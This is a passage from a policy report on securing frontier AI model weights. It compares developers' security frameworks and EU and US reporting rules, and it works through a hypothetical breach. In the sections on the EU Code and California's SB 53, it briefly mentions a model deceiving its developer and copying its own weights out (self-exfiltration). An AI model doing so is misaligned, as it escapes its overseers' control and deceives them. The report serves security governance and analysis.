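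The limit on outgoing data could also hold back research. For the theft of a 1-terabyte model to take two years, an enclave could send out at most about 1.4 gigabytes a day. Rinberg estimated that each person working with AI agents needs 35 megabytes a day, so the limit would support 39 people. Compressing the text would raise that to several hundred, though a thief could compress the weights too. The Standard suggests other ways to reduce outgoing data, such as deleting the model's written reasoning before an answer leaves the enclave.

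Slower work can harm security and safety research as well as the company's profits. A developer that fears losing its lead may refuse to isolate its model, and safety researchers also need access to the weights. The ban on trying out code inside an enclave would be especially hard on people who study a model's internal workings, since they often have to explore before they know what to look for.

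The task force replies that a developer can keep most research outside the enclaves and accept the full burden only when it has a model worth protecting at SL5. Comer and Young likewise report that security and usability can be balanced if designers start from what users need. Both replies are more convincing for running a model than for inventing one. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose five similar levels for protecting research know-how, and the highest would require isolated workplaces and intensive vetting even for researchers who never touch the weights.

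### Secrecy and outside scrutiny

An isolated facility also hides its owner's mistakes. At SL4, RAND advises developers to restrict details of how they protect the weights, which keeps useful information from spies but also from independent experts. Restrictions on former custodians might discourage those people from reporting a danger, depending on how the company words the restrictions. And if a company uses a powerful model only internally, the public cannot notice if the model behaves badly.

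RAND requires security reviews by external specialists from SL2 upward, and at SL3 the developer must pay an elite outside team to test its security, with access to the system's design and code. Evaluators of the model itself could also work inside the facility and take out only their conclusions. Published standards help too, because experts can criticise a design without learning which locks a particular building uses.

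The hardest decision is who should certify the finished facility. The SL5 Standard bases its rooms on secure facilities that government inspectors accredit. Under the Standard, the company's own chief security officer or site security manager would certify the rooms, and the task force lists as an open question whether that offers meaningful assurance. An outside inspector with a clearance could see the facility without exposing it, and would have less reason than an employee to approve a cheaper substitute.

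## What developers promise and what the law requires

No law yet requires a developer to reach any of RAND's five security levels. The leading developers decide for themselves how well to guard their weights, and publish frameworks describing what they do. European and Californian rules require the largest developers to have such a framework, and sometimes to report a breach.

### Five developers' commitments

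Under most of the frameworks, the developer tests a model for dangerous abilities and promises stronger security once the model reaches a capability threshold.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) does this most explicitly. If a model could seriously help weapon makers or hackers, Google recommends "Security Level 2+", which is RAND's SL2 with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. It recommends level 3 once a model has substantially sped up AI development, and level 4 once a model can replace any of Google's own AI research teams at a similar cost.

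Google accepts that states might want a model that is good at hacking, but it expects automated defences to adapt and judges that more security would hold back innovation too much. For weapons, it argues that the groups who would gain most from a model's help are unlikely to be able to steal it. That is probably true, but they could use a model that someone else stole and shared. When someone posted Meta's LLaMA weights on 4chan, for example, anyone could download them.

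The framework also has a large exception that lets Google accept weaker security than it recommends if the protection matches what other developers give similar models. If every developer reasoned this way, they could all lower their security to the level of the least careful one.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards before release for a model with "High" capability, and during development as well for one with "Critical" capability. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to satisfy Californian and European law, lists the security measures, including encrypted weights, approval by several people, staff screening, and running models in a sandbox that blocks most outgoing connections by default. The list covers insiders but doesn't specify a class of outside attacker, so a reader can't tell whether OpenAI is trying to stop a criminal gang or an intelligence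 agency.

xAI (2026) has the most ambitious list of attackers, which includes sophisticated criminals, insiders and "state-sponsored actors". But it bases its security on NIST SP 800-171, a catalogue for contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified government information. NIST publishes a supplement, SP 800-172, for contractors that advanced state hackers are likely to target, and xAI's security measures cite only the basic catalogue.

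Meta updated its framework in April 2026, according to its *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). The new *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* focuses on catastrophic risks from chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The 2025 framework it replaced promised to protect the most dangerous models from theft only as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable, which left Meta to decide how much security was practicable.

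The table compares the other four, including Anthropic, whose framework has changed the most.

| | What triggers stronger protection | Attackers in scope | Attackers left out | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Help with chemical or biological weapons; automated AI research | "Most attackers" | Sophisticated insiders; insiders working for a state | Chief executive and a safety officer approve; board and a trust oversee; outside review in some cases |
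| Google DeepMind | Help with weapons, hacking or manipulation (level 2+); faster AI research (3); automated AI research (4) | At level 2+, insiders and well-resourced non-state groups | At level 2+, states | Internal governance bodies; penetration tests |
| OpenAI | High capability, before release; Critical capability, during development | Insiders; no outside class named | None named | Internal advisers recommend, leadership decides, a board committee oversees; outside auditors |
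| xAI | No capability trigger for security | Non-state groups, insiders, states | None named | Outside auditors; yearly review of the list of attackers |

### How Anthropic's ASL-3 standard changed

Anthropic switched on its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company's previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, didn't need them, but that coming models were increasingly likely to.

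The standard came from Anthropic's promise in September 2023 not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable (Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2025). In October 2024 the company replaced detailed requirements with broader goals and published a non-binding list of planned controls. According to Anthropic (2026), these included requiring several people to approve access to weights, sweeping for hidden microphones, and planting decoy files of fake weights to expose intruders.

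Anthropic narrowed the standard on 14 May 2025, eight days before it took effect. The standard had already excluded "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. Anthropic argued that the danger from weapons came from many people using an unguarded model, which a universal jailbreak was more likely to cause than a theft. It also argued that insiders added little to the risk because few employees could steal the weights.

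The argument is reasonable for an insider who sells one copy to one buyer, but not for one who posts the file online, since a single employee could give a very large number of people a model without safeguards. The timing also made it look as if Anthropic had weakened its standard just before having to meet it, although the company called the change minor and its planned controls had included a programme against insider threats.

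A much bigger change came in February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic recommends roughly SL4 security for models that could replace scarce weapons experts or automate AI research, but only as part of its industry-wide recommendations. For models that could automate AI research, those recommendations also include controls on insiders with the highest access, including the chief executive. The 2025 standard excluded these insiders.

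Anthropic says it made the change because a careful developer that pauses alone may let careless ones set the pace. It now promises to delay a highly capable model either when the company clearly leads and can't yet make a strong case that the risk is contained, or when all its close competitors have strong protections and its own are worse. It says it would also consider pausing in other cases.

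Critics disagree about how much this matters. The blogger thezvi concluded in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that almost no meaningful commitments on releasing models remained, because Anthropic promises good arguments and then decides for itself which arguments are good. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, is less critical in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It thinks it is better for a company to admit its constraints than to leave promises in place that it won't follow, but worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

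The change affects the security of existing models less than the criticism suggests, because Anthropic still promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. But it has dropped its promise to delay a more dangerous model until security matched the danger.

Anthropic's plans for stronger security have also changed. In May, it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October, it had run some of its work in prototype isolated environments to measure the lost productivity. It now plans to put some inference systems in such environments "in the near future" (Anthropic, 2026). It has also added goals for the physical security of data centres because it is building more of its own.

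### The European rules

Article 55(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for general-purpose models with "systemic risk" and the physical infrastructure they run on. A model normally falls into this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. An explanatory passage in the Act mentions accidental leaks, unauthorised releases, unauthorised access and theft. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) points out that the Act binds any company that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based.

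These duties began on 2 August 2025. The European Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The EU has since postponed its separate rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as some used in education and the courts.

"Adequate" is vague, so the EU also has a voluntary Code of Practice that explains how to comply. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta announced in July 2025 that it wouldn't sign. Meta still has to obey the Act and must show in some other way that its security is adequate.

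A company that signs the security chapter must write a "Security Goal" naming the attackers it means to stop. These must include outside groups that aren't states, insiders, and any other attackers the company expects. The protection must cover unauthorised access, theft, and a model copying its own weights out of the system, which the Code calls self-exfiltration. It must last until the company deletes or publishes the weights. A model is exempt if it is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, which is sensible because stealing it would gain the thief little.

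The Code probably explains why the companies' frameworks look so alike. xAI uses the Code's term "Security Goal", and OpenAI's list of protections follows the headings of the Code's appendix almost word for word. The shared format makes the frameworks easier to compare, but it also makes it easier for a company to fill in every heading without committing to much.

### California, New York and Washington

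California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and puts most of its duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger companies must publish and follow a framework that explains, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfer. The law doesn't set a security standard, but the state can fine a company up to $1 million for not following its published framework.

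This gives companies a reason to write cautiously. It also matters which document a promise appears in. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is its official framework under SB 53, but Anthropic addresses the law in a separate compliance document, so California may find it harder to enforce a promise that appears only in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The law still forbids false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever they appear.

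SB 53 also requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. But stealing a model's weights, or accessing them without authorisation, counts as an incident only if it results in death or injury. If a spy agency stole a model and quietly used it for research, the developer wouldn't have to report the theft under this part of the law. A model that tricked its developer and copied itself out could count as an incident even if nobody was hurt, as long as its behaviour showed that the risk of catastrophe had materially increased.

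In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed federal legislation that would close this gap by treating any unauthorised removal of a covered model's weights as an incident, whether or not it hurts anyone. Anthropic also notes that dangerous models may take less computing to train over time. If they do, thresholds like California's will miss some of them.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours to report an incident to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered theft of weights and "unauthorized use" of a model, if the event showed an increased risk of critical harm. The governor signed it that December after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law, so the final definitions are narrower.

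There is no equivalent federal law. The federal government created a review of new models in June 2026, but it is voluntary, so it doesn't impose a general duty to guard weights or report a theft. Individual companies may have made their own agreements. Anthropic, for example, agreed to report malicious activity when the government lifted its June export directive.

NIST's draft guide to data centre security, SP 800-239, is voluntary too, but developers that want government work might eventually have to follow it. Wiley Rein's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), a law firm alert, points out that earlier NIST guides became conditions of federal contracts.

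### Two weeks of harmless use

To see how these rules fit together, suppose that on 1 March 2027 outsiders begin using an unreleased model through a supplier's account. They build a few websites, harm nobody and never access the weights. The developer first learns of this on 15 March, when a journalist asks about it. The developer is a large American company that has signed the European Code and plans to sell the model in Europe.

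| Rule | Must the developer report this? | To whom | Deadline where the duty applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Perhaps, if the breach is "serious" | The Commission's AI Office | 20 March (five days) |
| California's SB 53 | No, because nobody got hurt and the weights are untouched | Office of Emergency Services | 30 March (15 days) |
| New York's RAISE Act | Almost certainly not, for similar reasons | Department of Financial Services | 18 March (72 hours) |
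| Federal review | No general duty | – | – |

The answer is hardest to determine under European rules. Signatories to the Code have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, such as theft of its weights. Two weeks of use by outsiders is certainly a breach, but it doesn't seem serious if they used the model only for a few websites. A developer could also argue that the Act doesn't yet apply because the model isn't on the European market. But the Code's security duties apply throughout a model's life, including development, so this argument is risky for a company about to sell the model there, and a cautious one would probably report the breach.

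If the developer hadn't signed the Code, it would probably have no duty to report, even in Europe. The Act itself requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", but it defines these incidents by their results, such as deaths, damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure.

Small changes to the facts can greatly change a company's legal duties. If the outsiders had copied the weights, the European duty would be clear, while California would still require nothing until somebody died or was injured. If they had seen customers' personal data, European privacy law would normally give the company 72 hours to tell a regulator. A company listed on an American stock exchange would also have to tell investors within four business days of deciding that the incident was material to them.

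None of the AI rules in the table requires the supplier to report anything. If the supplier noticed the outsiders on 3 March and didn't report them, it might have broken its contract, but the developer's deadlines would still run from 15 March. The developer also has no general duty to tell the public or the approved organisations that were relying on limited access.

The deadlines start when the developer learns of the incident, so a company with poor monitoring can go longer without having to report. Requiring developers to keep and review access logs would help more than shortening the deadlines.

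The companies' own promises fill only part of this gap. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months and promises to describe in it noteworthy departures from the protections it had reported. A supplier's lapse might appear there months later. Google DeepMind aims to inform governments if a model has reached a critical capability level and poses a material risk that Google hasn't dealt with. But Google may skip the capability test for a low-risk release to a few trusted testers, so it might not know whether a model that leaked through a tester had reached that level.

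### What outsiders can check

Anyone can read the frameworks and see whether they change. It is much harder to find out whether the locks work.

OpenAI and xAI both cite SOC 2 Type II reports, in which an outside auditor tests whether a company's stated controls worked over a period of months. OpenAI also has ISO 27001 certification, which covers how a company manages its security. These assessments can catch a firm that claims to require multi-factor login and doesn't, but they don't show that its controls would stop an intelligence agency.

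Anthropic goes further in one respect, because in some cases it must give its Risk Report to an outside reviewer with almost nothing removed and ask for a public assessment within 30 days. The reviewers can't have a financial interest in the company, and they comment on whether its redactions are reasonable. But the policy requires this automatically only when a model has reached the threshold for automated AI research and the public version of the report omits so much that readers can't judge it. Otherwise, Anthropic must arrange an outside review only if the trust that helps oversee the company asks for one, and that review may be private. Under the policy, reviewers should also be experts in testing models for dangerous abilities, which is a different skill from breaking into networks. About once a year, a separate outside review checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but it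 doesn't assess whether they worked.

Anthropic also assesses its own progress on its roadmap. In October, it said it had "broadly achieved" the substance of its isolated-network project, although the original goal included physical security controls that it had mostly put aside. It was more precise about finding jailbreaks, reporting that an automated system beat the best human entry from its public reward programme in 23 of 24 comparisons and matched it in the other. This claim is much better because a reviewer with access to the data could check it, but outsiders still have to take Anthropic's word for it.

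GovAI welcomes the roadmap and Risk Reports but notes that they "still largely rely on self-reporting". The independent assessment *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* praises the new 2+ level but calls Google's governance section "thin" and finds little outside accountability.

The EU's AI Office has more power than any of these reviewers, since it can demand documents and evaluate a model itself, but it may lack the staff to use that power well. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that governments struggle to pay for the technical expertise this work needs. California relies more on developers' own reports, though it also protects employees who warn of serious dangers.

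Even a good outside test leaves a lot of doubt. If testers had a 30% chance of breaking in on each attempt, as in the earlier example, the developer would still withstand five attempts in a row about 17% of the time. It is therefore much easier for outsiders to learn that a developer's security is bad than to confirm that it is good.

### How much to publish

Developers have a security reason to withhold some information. Anthropic redacts parts of its roadmap partly to avoid telling attackers about its current protections. A detailed list of defences also shows which ones a developer lacks, and an incident report can reveal how long an intruder went unnoticed. California's law allows companies to redact their frameworks for security reasons. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as the security concern allows, and keep the full version for five years.

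But secrecy also protects companies from embarrassment. If every provider claims "layered controls", customers can't tell which one is safer, and a government can't tell whether to intervene. Secrecy also keeps other developers from learning from a company's mistakes. Spies may know more about a company's weaknesses than its customers do, because spies have the time and money to look for them.

Much of the information outsiders need would be of little use to an attacker. Anthropic's 2024 disclosure that it planned to use decoy weights may even have made theft harder, because a thief who knows about the decoys can't be sure a stolen file is real. Publishing the decoys' locations, however, would make them useless. Similarly, a company could publish which attackers it means to stop, who tested its defences, how many serious weaknesses they found and how long it took to fix them. It could keep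 secret its network plans, alarm settings and the names of staff with access.

A weakness the company hasn't fixed yet is the hardest information to share. It makes sense to tell a regulator in confidence first and the public once it is fixed. But a regulator that collected such reports from every developer would hold a list of their weak points, and a state that wanted the model weights might try to steal that list first.
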